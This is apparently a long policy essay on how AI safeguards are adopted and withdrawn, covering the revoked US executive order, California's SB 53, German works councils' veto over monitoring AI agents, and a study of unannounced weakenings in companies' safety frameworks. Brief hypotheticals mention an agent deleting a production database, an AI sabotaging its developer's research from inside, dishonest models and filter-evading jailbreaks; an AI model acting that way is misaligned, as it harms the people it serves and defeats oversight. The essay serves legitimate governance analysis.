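The US federal government has adopted and then withdrawn an AI safeguard. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later used, to report their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office. Three days later, he signed another order requiring officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted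 with the new policy.

The reporting duty was adopted with one signature and ended with another, and nobody could veto either step. In the two-state model, this is a symmetrical rule with no consents required in either direction. Such a safeguard lasts only until someone with the power to revoke it dislikes it, and this one lasted less than fifteen months. It is debatable how much protection the country lost, since the order served mostly to gather information and gave no agency the power to stop a release.

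In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed turning the reporting duty into a regulation, but it did not finish the rule before the change of government. A final regulation would have taken longer to remove because agencies must normally publish a proposed repeal and consider comments, as they do when adopting a rule. Courts can also strike down a poorly reasoned repeal.

### Who could block what under the 2026 proposals

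The federal proposals of autumn 2026 would give the government some power to block models and training, rather than changes to safeguards. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

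In principle, withdrawing a safeguard could create such a risk. If a developer removed the biology filters from a model able to help build a weapon, the government might persuade a judge that the removal had created one. But the government would have to learn of the removal, gather evidence and go to court while the model was running without filters. Smaller withdrawals that each raise the risk slightly would never meet the standard individually.

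*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes further rules. The government could block risky training, and companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would in effect delay one kind of internal release. But a company can withdraw a safeguard from an existing model without training or releasing anything, so neither the power to block training nor the waiting period would apply. The evaluators might notice the withdrawal, and legislators could make the risk assessments cover planned withdrawals. They could do this by adding one sentence to the bill, roughly that a developer must reassess a model before weakening a safeguard that the last assessment relied on.

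Federal law could also remove safeguards that states have adopted. DWT describes a presidential order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a White House framework that calls for national rules to override state ones. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, though the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. California cannot veto federal pre-emption, and by its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

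For incident reports, however, California's legislators planned for a federal withdrawal. The state's emergency office may let developers follow a federal reporting standard if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's. If the federal standard stops meeting that test, the office must cancel the arrangement, and the state duty applies again. This fallback resembles Aarne and Petrie's baseline for AI chips. Legislators could do the same for safeguards, so that a developer that drops its own version of a protection must meet a statutory minimum.

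### Telling the regulator before or after

The reasoning behind SB 53 is the best defence of letting companies disclose changes after making them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the dilemma policymakers face. If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own protections and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. On this view, requiring permission for every change would lock in protections before anyone knows whether they are the right ones.

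Some changes are also urgent. If a biology filter begins to block doctors' questions during an outbreak, the developer should loosen it the same day. The number of changes would also overwhelm a small agency. If ten developers each adjusted five thresholds a week, a ten-person office would have to judge 2,600 changes a year, or five a week per person, without the developers' data. California's Attorney General was still building an AI accountability programme in February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

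These are good arguments against requiring officials to approve every adjustment, but weaker ones for allowing 30 days to publish. A company seldom rewrites its framework in an emergency. Lawyers and executives work on the text for weeks and ought to have their reasons before they decide, so they could publish the text and the reasons on the day the change takes effect. SB 53 already requires same-day publication when a company releases a model, and staff are at least as busy then.

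Advance notice can help even when expert regulators are scarce, because it doesn't require anyone in government to judge the change. A week's warning gives employees, customers and outside evaluators time to object, and it would let a capable regulator step in when one exists. The delay matters most for irreversible harms such as the theft of a model's weights. Later disclosure is also less useful when the recipient can't act on it. California's Attorney General can punish a developer for breaking its framework, but SB 53 provides no way to make the developer restore a promise it has lawfully deleted. Ziosi, too, concludes that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating developers, because without one it would be trusting far more than verifying.

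Public advance notice can also help attackers, because if they know a filter will weaken next Tuesday, they know when to try. Companies could instead notify a regulator of such changes confidentially, as they already do with internal risk summaries, and publish only changes to the framework. SB 53 allows the same 30 days whether a developer tightens its framework or loosens it. Legislators could instead let developers add protections immediately, as the FDA lets drug makers add warnings, and require notice only before they weaken one. This distinction would be hard to apply to revisions that do both, such as replacing a strict rule on one risk with a broader but softer rule on several.

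## German works councils and the monitoring of AI use at work

German employment law already treats starting and stopping monitoring differently, but in the opposite direction. An employer needs the consent of its staff's elected representatives to introduce a system that could monitor staff, but apparently needs nobody's consent to end the monitoring. When the monitoring system is also a safeguard against an AI system, the law closely resembles the adoption-only veto in the logging example.

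### Consent before monitoring starts

Staff can elect a works council in any workplace that normally has at least five permanent employees with voting rights, according to the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation of the *Works Constitution Act* (2001). On many matters, including planned uses of AI, the employer only has to inform and consult the council. But section 87(1) lists fourteen matters on which the employer needs the council's agreement. Number 6 is the introduction and use of technology "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of staff.

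The courts ask only whether a device is suitable for monitoring, although the word "designed" suggests that the employer's purpose matters. Ius Laboris' *A guide to digital technology and the works council in German workplaces* (2020) explains that the employer need not intend to monitor anyone, and that courts have applied the rule to an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet. The rule therefore covers a logger that a security team buys only to catch misbehaving AI agents, if a manager could use the logs to see how an engineer works.

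The rule does not cover monitoring without technical devices. DATAKONTEXT's *Handbuch Arbeitnehmerdatenschutz* (2016) cites decisions of the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), Germany's highest court for employment disputes, that exempt timing work with a hand-operated stopwatch and using private detectives to watch staff. An employer could in principle pay somebody to read through the agents' work without asking the council. But agents produce far too much for a person to read, so a company with many agents needs automated monitoring, which the council can veto.

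If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, and its ruling replaces the agreement. This makes the council's veto weaker than an absolute one. The legal publisher Haufe documents a case from the early 1980s in which a steel trader and its council went to such a committee over a telephone system that recorded staff calls. Suppose a council that dislikes monitoring consents to 30% of proposals, and nobody can block withdrawal. In the two-state model, the safeguard is then in place 23% of the time. If a committee also approves half of the proposals that the council refuses, this rises to 39%.

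The council can also act against a monitor that is already running. Covington warns that a court can suspend an AI system until the employer has completed the process, and that a council can claim its rights over a system introduced before the council existed. A logger that has worked for years could therefore be suspended after the staff elect their first council. Under the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 23. März 2021* (2021), a council that the employer bypassed can have the unlawful situation ended but not its consequences reversed. If an unauthorised logger had caught an agent copying customer data, the council could have the logger stopped, but the company could presumably keep any fixes it had made in response.

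### Can a council demand monitoring?

On 28 November 1989, in a decision about electronic time recording (1 ABR 97/88), the Federal Labour Court held that the works council's right has "a defensive function against the introduction of such technical monitoring equipment" (quoted in Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*). The right protects employees' privacy, so a council that used it to demand monitoring would be acting against its purpose. The council can therefore refuse monitoring equipment or bargain over its form, but it cannot make the employer install it.

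The same reasoning suggests that an employer can remove a monitor without the council's consent. Number 6 mentions introduction and use, not removal, and its purpose is to protect staff from surveillance, which removing a monitor does not increase.

Smaller changes probably follow the same pattern, in which monitoring is easier to reduce than to increase or restore. If the security team lowers the scanner's alarm threshold so that it flags more of the engineers' sessions, it changes the use of the device to their disadvantage and probably needs the council's consent. Raising the threshold probably needs no consent, unless the agreement with the council fixes the threshold. If the manager abolishes the logger and a successor wants it back, the council can treat this as a new introduction, which may require another round of bargaining.

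A dispute at a residential care home tested the 1989 ruling. In 2018 the home's employers dropped a plan for electronic time recording while negotiating it with the works council. The council still wanted the system, partly to protect the staff's health. In July 2021 the regional labour court in Hamm sided with the council. According to Noerr, the court found nothing in number 6 that made it purely defensive, and concluded that a council could have a say in whether to introduce a device. Two weeks later, the regional court in Munich let another council take the same demand to a conciliation committee, because the committee did not "obviously lack competence" (Luther's *No obvious lack of competence of a conciliation committee*).

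If the Hamm court's view had prevailed, councils would have nearly had a two-way veto, because a council that could demand a monitor could demand it back as soon as the employer removed it. Noerr, a law firm, objected that such a right would impose an operating structure and its costs on the company. That objection is stronger against a monitor the employer never wanted than against one it chose and now wants to drop, though the employer would have to keep paying in both cases.

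The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) reversed the Hamm ruling in its *Beschluss vom 13. September 2022* (2022), but on different grounds from those of 1989. Section 87(1) gives the council a say only where legislation has not already settled the matter. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice had held that employers must have an objective, reliable and accessible system for measuring daily working time. The German judges read this duty into a general clause of the Arbeitsschutzgesetz, a German workplace safety statute. Employers therefore already had to record working time, so the council had no right to demand that they do so.

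The council lost the case, but employers across Germany learned that they had to do most of what it had asked for. The court also held that the council could take the initiative on how to record working time under number 7 on the list (health protection), but could not insist on an electronic system, because paper records may be enough for some kinds of work. GÖRG (2023) reports that in May 2023 the regional court in Munich added that an employer cannot put off a council's initiative by waiting for parliament to pass more detailed rules.

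Employers had feared that works councils would gain a right to demand any device covered by number 6, according to Betriebs-Berater's *Erfurter Kunstgriff bei der Arbeitszeiterfassung* (2022). The court neither granted this right nor ruled it out in general, so its 1989 decision on the point still stands.

### Which uses of AI need consent

A medical technology company let employees use ChatGPT in the company's web browser, through accounts they had created privately. The group works council asked the labour court in Hamburg for an interim order to stop this. According to Rödl & Partner's *AI systems in the employment relationship* (2024), the court refused in January 2024 because the employer could not see when or how each person used ChatGPT, or what they asked. OpenAI might record all of this, but that did not put staff under pressure from being monitored by their employer. The browser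 kept a history, but the council had already agreed to the browser's use.

The decision makes sense as a matter of privacy, but it gives employers in a hurry an incentive to start with less supervision of AI use. A company that gives its staff an AI tool and doesn't record its use may avoid the veto under number 6. If it provides the same tool through company accounts and logs the prompts, it needs the council's agreement before anybody uses the system productively, according to Covington's guidance of July 2026. Even a company that keeps no records may have to negotiate over other matters. Covington lists clear rules on how staff may use AI as a separate subject for co-determination, although the Hamburg court did not accept that the guidelines in its case required co-determination.

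AI agents make it harder to separate monitoring the software from monitoring the person using it. Suppose an agent deletes a production database at 2 a.m. The log records the deletion, the engineer's instruction that led to it, and that the engineer was working at that hour. The security team needs the instruction to tell whether the agent acted on its own or did as it was told. A manager could use the same log to judge the engineer's skill or working hours.

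Earlier rulings locate the boundary only roughly. In 2016 the Federal Labour Court held that a company could run a Facebook page without the works council's consent but needed consent to let visitors post comments, because a comment could identify a particular employee (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Ausgewählte Rechtsprechung zur Mitbestimmung des Betriebsrats*, 2021). In 2017 the court held that an employer could check employees' names against EU terrorism lists without the council's consent, because the results contained no information about anyone's conduct at work or related to it (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2017).

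By analogy, the veto might not apply to a scanner that reported only technical faults in an agent and nothing about who was using the agent. But removing names may not be enough. SHRM's *Germany headset system monitoring subject to co-determination* describes a case in which the rule applied to headsets even though the company could not link their use to individual employees.

### Two-way vetoes in the same legal system

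German law sometimes restricts an employer's freedom to withdraw a safeguard. Under section 9(3) of the Occupational Safety Act (Arbeitssicherheitsgesetz), an employer needs the works council's consent both to appoint and to remove a company doctor or a workplace safety specialist. The same paragraph requires consent to extend or narrow their duties, so the employer cannot avoid the rule on removal by cutting a doctor's duties instead.

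An employer might try to get around the rule by dismissing the doctor as an employee without formally removing the doctor from the role. The Federal Labour Court largely prevented this in 1988. According to Haufe's *Kündigung eines Betriebsarztes*, the court held that the dismissal is void if the council has not consented to the removal and nothing has replaced its consent, at least when the reasons for the dismissal are inseparable from the doctor's work in the role. This is a useful precedent for cases where a budget cut shuts down a monitor without anybody deciding to remove it, because the judges considered whether the safeguard would survive the employer's decision, whatever the employer called it.

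In another example, regional courts in Düsseldorf and Cologne have held that ending an employee's part-time telework is a transfer, which requires the council's involvement. The Düsseldorf court reasoned that if assigning somebody to telework changes the job enough to count as a transfer, ending the arrangement must count as one too.

A company doctor protects the staff who elect the council, so the council has a reason to keep a good one. Staff also have an interest in both the introduction and the end of telework. The 1989 ruling treats monitoring only as something staff need protection from. On that premise, a veto over introducing monitoring but not over ending it is consistent with these other rules, because consent is required where staff interests are at risk, and ending monitoring removes the risk to their privacy.

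### People outside the workplace

This is a good justification for the veto over adoption but a weaker one for having no check on withdrawal, because it covers only one of the interests that a safety monitor affects. When the manager switches off the agents' logs, the engineers regain some privacy, but the customers whose data the agents handle lose some protection. Those customers have no vote in works council elections, and the Act requires the council and the employer to work together for the good of the employees and the establishment. Neither has the job of representing customers, though an employer that fears lawsuits may do so indirectly.

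The premise can also be wrong about the staff. The care home's council wanted electronic time recording, which number 6 covers, because it thought the records would protect its members. Agent logs could do the same. If an agent deletes the database without being told to and there is no log, the engineer on duty may get the blame. Some engineers might therefore want to keep existing logs, but a purely defensive right does not let their council insist on keeping them.

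Extending the council's veto to withdrawal would help in those cases. In the others, the council could keep its veto over adoption, and a safety officer with a duty to consider customers could have a veto over withdrawal. If the two disagreed, the company could still be left with a monitor that the staff have come to resent, so the council would need a way to reopen the terms, for example if a manager misused the logs.

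The employer and the council could arrange part of this when they negotiate the council's consent. Their agreement could require four weeks' notice to the safety officer before anyone switches off the logger. The council might readily accept this, since it would extend the logging of engineers by only four weeks. But if the council and the employer no longer want the clause, they can cancel it together, and the customers have no say in that either.

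### Logs that reveal less about staff

The simplest way to reduce the conflict is to build a monitor that is less useful for surveillance. The logger could replace each engineer's name with a code, and the security team would see only the codes. To identify an engineer after an alarm, a security officer and a council member would each have to enter a key. The agreement could also forbid managers to use the logs in appraisals, and require the employer to delete each session after 60 days if it raised no alarm.

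Most of this would probably still require the council's consent, because a device can be suitable for monitoring even if the rules forbid the misuse. But the council would have less reason to refuse. IG Metall Baden-Württemberg, a regional branch of the metalworkers' union, describes surveillance of performance and behaviour as employees' greatest fear about AI assistants, and wants councils to rule it out from the start. A believable ban on appraisals would address that fear. It would not satisfy every council if Luther is right that some obstruct new software merely to exercise their rights. However, Luther writes for employers, and a council that has seen managers misuse earlier systems may have good reasons for what looks like obstruction.

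These limits make the monitor somewhat less effective. If the company discovers a new kind of misbehaviour in June, it cannot search January's logs for earlier cases. The council member's key also gives the council a small veto during an incident, when a delay of minutes may matter. The agreement could let the security officer open the record alone in an emergency and tell the council within a day. In a team of three, the codes hide very little. Still, a slightly weaker monitor that staff accept is usually better than a stronger one they block, and people who trust the logger have less reason to welcome its removal.

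### A legal duty to keep logs

The 2022 decision suggests a firmer solution, which is to require the record by statute. The council then cannot veto its adoption, and the employer cannot lawfully stop keeping it. The court noted that EU regulations that apply directly count as legislation for this purpose. The AI Act is such a regulation, so a council could not refuse the logs that the Act requires for high-risk systems. A coding agent would ordinarily not be high-risk, so the council would keep its veto over logging the agent's use.

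How much protection the duty gives would depend on its wording. If a law required only "records of what AI agents do", the council and the employer could still bargain over their form, as they can over working time. A council worried about privacy and an employer worried about cost might agree on a daily summary that no scanner can use. The law would have to specify at least which actions to record, in what detail and for how long. It would also have to limit who may read the records, or it would override the staff's privacy.

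A duty under foreign law does not displace a works council's rights. When the Federal Labour Court decided whether legislation had done so, it disregarded the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an anti-fraud law that mattered to the employer. California's SB 53 obliges a large AI developer to follow its own safety framework. If such a developer has a German office and promises in its framework to log every agent's actions, the works council there could still refuse the logging. The developer would then have to reach an agreement with the council, win before the conciliation committee, keep the agents out of that office, or rewrite the promise.

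Germany may soon make adoption easier. Covington expects employers' associations and unions to propose changes under the governing coalition's growth programme, which aims to let companies introduce AI faster while respecting co-determination. Faster agreement would bring in useful monitors sooner but would not make them last longer. In the two-state model, if somebody proposes withdrawal every year and nobody can block it, the safeguard is in place only half the time, even if the council always consents to adoption.

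## How published safety commitments have changed

An AI company can usually rewrite its safety framework without anyone else's consent, unlike a German employer that wants to monitor its staff. Outsiders can object only to the changes they notice. In September 2026, Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how many of these changes a reader could learn about from the companies' own explanations. About three quarters of the existing commitments that changed had become weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. The companies clearly announced only a little over a third of all changes.

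### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that kept their promise at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. The collection contains 43 versions, plus nine companion documents such as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Five developers had issued only one version, so there was nothing to compare. The other seven had revised theirs 19 times, and Zhu traced twelve of those revisions commitment by commitment. Anthropic had published redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit, for most of the seven revisions Zhu left out.

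Zhu counted any statement in which a developer takes on a practice as a commitment, whether it says "must" or only "may". For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the later one, even if the developer had moved or reworded it, and classified the commitment as unchanged in substance, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. "Relocated" means that the commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Commitments found only in the later version were classified as added. The comparison produced 710 records.

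Fairly small edits can count as material changes. If a developer promises to test for several dangers "including" cyberattacks and later drops cyberattacks from the list, the promise has become narrower. The same edit would not narrow a promise that introduced the list with "for example", because that promise never required testing for cyberattacks in particular.

Zhu then read each developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement post, and considered what someone who read nothing else would learn. Zhu classed a change as announced if that reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the account pointed to the commitment, or to its general kind, without giving the direction or the substance, and silent otherwise.

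Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need improving, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Its changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Zhu counts the change as partly announced because readers can't tell from the entry whether the discussions became more or less frequent.

### The silent revision rate

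The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. Let M be the number of material changes in a revision, P the number that are partly announced and S the number that are silent. Then:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0 contains 86 material changes. Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partly announced and 27 as silent. The strict rate, which counts both partly announced and silent changes, is 58/86, or 67%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 27/86, or 31%.

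Anthropic clearly announced that it was dropping its promise to pause, and explained at length in its post on the new version that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". It was less clear about when it would test its models. Version 2.2 had required a full assessment after a model became notably more capable, or after six months of accumulated improvements. In the post, Anthropic gave the new timetable, a Risk Report every three to six months, but did not say that it had removed the old triggers. Anthropic did not mention that it had also deleted a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline.

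Only nine of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 stayed materially the same in this revision. Zhu counts more than 14,000 words of explanation, but Anthropic mostly gave its reasons by theme rather than for each commitment.

For the eight revisions that came with an account of what changed, the accounts leave out 252 of 392 material changes (64%) on a strict reading and 118 (30%) on a lenient one.

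| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
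| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver (South Korea), 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

xAI has no rate because it published no account of any revision, so the pooled figures leave out the developer that explained least. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

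The rates also depend on whether Zhu counts changes by commitment or by section. If a developer announces one change in a section and omits four others, counting by commitment gives four silent changes, while counting by section gives none. By section, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The section figures are probably better for deciding which parts of a framework to reread, but the commitment figures are better for somebody who relies on one particular promise.

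### Weaker commitments and new ones

Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially. (The rows above add up to 307 because of a discrepancy in the study's own tables, which doesn't affect the percentage.) Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which raises the share a little. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%.

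Zhu counts the 173 additions separately because an addition has no earlier text to compare it with, so it can't be classed as a strengthening or a weakening. If they are included, weakenings make up only about 48% of some 480 material changes. But a new sentence that begins "we may" also counts as an addition, and even a dozen new promises to publish things do not replace a promise to stop, so this figure does not show that the frameworks became slightly stronger overall.

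The additions still matter for judging particular companies. Meta's April 2026 revision added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more of the old ones than it weakened, so it would be misleading to say only that Meta weakened its framework. The revision did loosen one important rule, which had been not to release models with a "high" risk rating. The rule is now to deploy them with mitigations, provided there is strong evidence that the mitigations work. Meta stated this change plainly in its changelog. Meta has revised the framework again since Zhu's study, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites the new version, 2.1, from October.

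Only 103 of the 480 changes are directly about safeguards, meaning security or measures to reduce risk. Another 60 concern what a developer must do after a worrying test result, including rules on pausing. Many of the others concern how a developer tests its models, what it publishes and who is in charge. The 75% covers safety promises in general, and the figure for safeguards alone could be higher or lower.

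### Why weakenings are harder to see

On the strict reading, 70% of changes that weaken safety commitments are silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthen them.

| Kind of change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Added (151) | 38% | 35% | 27% |

When developers describe changes to their safety commitments, they leave out weakenings and strengthenings almost equally often. But when they mention a weakening, they are more likely to say what changed without saying in which direction than when they mention a strengthening. For example, Google DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" its capability thresholds. One threshold had described AI progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Google DeepMind changed this to "from historical rates", which removed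 the number that an outsider could have checked.

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, a term Diane Vaughan used to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a specialised organisation, no group sees everything the organisation has done. The people who write a changelog know which changes they intended, but they can't record changes they didn't notice. This would explain why a third of all changes are only partly announced, but it gives no reason for weakenings to be less visible than strengthenings.

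John Meyer, Brian Rowan and Nils Brunsson described decoupling, in which organisations keep the formal structure they display separate from what they do. Such an organisation would talk more about the promises it adds than about those it loosens. The gap between 70% and 52% fits this, but Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the writers may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

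Limited space is another possible explanation. A revision usually weakens far more commitments than it strengthens, so a writer might summarize the weakenings together and describe the few strengthenings one by one. Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 is evidence against this, because the company strengthened ten commitments and weakened only six, yet announced eight of the strengthenings and none of the weakenings.

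One revision is not enough to draw a conclusion from, and the wider pattern is fragile. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but in four of those seven the developer strengthened only two or four commitments. If Zhu had classed one more strengthening as silent in each of those four, strengthenings would have been silent more often there. If weakenings and strengthenings were equally likely to be silent, a pooled gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but that calculation treats changes from the same revision as independent, which Zhu acknowledges overstates precision.

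### How reliable the coding is

A version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped code all 710 records. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. The model coded the full set three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 records where any of the new codes differed from the existing ones. Fresh copies of the model coded those 249 records again without seeing the earlier answers, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

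The models agreed well on whether a change was material and in which direction it went, but much less on whether the developer had announced it. On announcements, the two other models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

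Nearly all these disagreements are about the line between announced and partly announced. For instance, Anthropic's version 2.2 included a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances, and version 3.0 does not. The company's post doesn't mention deletion. Zhu first classed the removal as partly announced, then changed it to announced because Anthropic had said in general terms that it was moving to more realistic commitments. Another reader could reasonably class it differently.

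This weakens the case for decoupling more than it weakens the headline result. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings exists only on the strict reading, so it depends on the distinction the coders found hardest to make. When Zhu re-examined the disputed records, the strict rate barely changed, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate is therefore weak evidence, even though the models agreed with Zhu's final codes on it 94% of the time.

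Zhu was the only human who coded the records, and also wrote the rules, had a hypothesis and settled the disputes. The other coders were all models from one family, made by one of the companies in the study. As with Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers, several checks add little if the checkers miss the same errors. Zhu has published the sample and instructions, so two or three people could test the result fairly easily.

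Even with perfect coding, Zhu's method would measure only the text of safety frameworks. It would not record a manager switching off a monitor without changing the framework. GovAI's researchers read the same Anthropic rewrite and stressed that the company was weakening only its promises about future protections, not any of its existing ones. Changes to the text still matter because, under SB 53, weaker wording can make it lawful to withdraw a safeguard later.

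The study also has no comparison group. Banks and airlines may announce their rule changes just as poorly. The 64% figure is enough to conclude that readers miss a lot, but concluding that AI companies are unusually secretive would require a similar count for another industry.

### Scoring frameworks and logging edits

Stelling and colleagues had taken a different approach in December 2025. They scored how strong the twelve frameworks were, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. People did the scoring, and two further researchers reviewed every score. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the weakness seems to be a choice. (Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company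 that came third.)

One group of criteria covers whether a developer promises to keep checking that its safeguards still work. This bears directly on withdrawal, because a company that doesn't check its safeguards can lose one without deciding to. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, at 43% each, and six of the twelve scored 10% or less.

Each score describes only one version of a framework. Anthropic ranked first with version 2.2, but two months after the scores came out, it weakened or removed most of that version's commitments. Stelling and colleagues could follow changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, which revised their frameworks during the assessment. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards, but xAI had dropped that commitment by August. Google DeepMind replaced a statement that a safety case "will be updated" with one that it "may be updated if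 deemed necessary". These human readings agree with Zhu's coding but are not an independent check on it, because Zhu gave the coders several of them as worked examples.

The Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, keeps a log called Watchtower of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. The log also records suspected violations, which neither Zhu nor Stelling and colleagues look for. It has no defined measure or reliability test, and the Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so the log is better for finding cases than for estimating how common they are.

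xAI's honesty threshold shows how the methods complement each other. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model for coding. In June 2026 the company replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk, again without an account. Zhu's coding captures the second event and the Midas Project's log the first. A reader who had only one of them would miss that xAI set the limit aside in practice about ten months before deleting it.

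### A duty to list every change

Zhu argues that a general statement satisfies both SB 53's duty to justify a change and the EU Code's duty to provide a changelog. A company could justify a change by writing "We have made our testing commitments more flexible to reflect what we have learned" without saying which tests it no longer has to run. The strict rate of silence also did not fall after SB 53 took effect. It was 60% for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect.

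Zhu therefore proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. The list for Anthropic's version 3.0 would have had 86 entries, one of them roughly "Removed: the commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards".

The evidence that listing helps is suggestive. Developers that published more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, with a correlation of −0.58, compared with −0.24 for the length of the account. But the correlation shrinks to −0.13 if the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover. One small Anthropic revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, is more persuasive evidence. Zhu found five material changes, and the redline marked all of them. Without the redline, two of the five would have been silent on the strict reading.

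In its version history, Anthropic had described that revision as two clarifications that did not significantly change the substance, plus smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu classed four of the five changes as weakenings. Either Anthropic understated the changes, or Zhu's threshold for "material" is low, or both. A legal duty would face the same disagreement, because the developer would decide what belonged on the list.

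Zhu says a redline would satisfy the duty automatically. That seems too generous, since a redline marks what changed but not whether the commitment became stronger or weaker, and Anthropic didn't say which anywhere for two of the five changes. Anyone with both versions can make a redline in minutes, but only the developer can provide its own statement that a commitment is now weaker, which would give a regulator or a journalist something to hold the company to.

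Checking a changelog requires both the old and new versions of a document. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier texts of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so nobody can check its changelog against them. Developers replaced nine other files without changing the version label. Most of these edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the scope of its framework, which then no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones. A rule requiring developers to list changes would have to cover such replacements too, and require developers to keep every old version online.

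The list Zhu proposes would still disclose changes after they took effect, so people could object beforehand only if the law also required advance notice.

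## Cases in which AI safeguards were loosened or removed

Zhu's counts do not show who wanted a change, who could have stopped it, or what resulted. Six cases supply some of that detail. In five, a company loosened or dropped a safeguard, and at least one of those changes was probably an improvement. In the sixth, a customer demanded that the developer withdraw a safeguard, and the developer refused.

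### Anthropic's security standard, May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard required the company to be highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights, including attempts by criminal gangs, corporate spies and its own employees. Version 2.1 of its policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a capable government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025, widened this exclusion to any employee who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

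As with any change to the policy, the CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board made the decision and only had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody else had a formal say. On its policy page, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and linked to a redline. Eight days after the change took effect, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. In the main text of the announcement, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls and promised further work against "more sophisticated insider threats", but did not mention that its policy had just stopped requiring protection against them.

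Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The standard addressed two dangers. The first was that many people with little training would get help making weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that gets any user past the filters than through theft of the model, which few employees were capable of anyway. The second was that an AI system able to replace a junior researcher might sabotage the company's work from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

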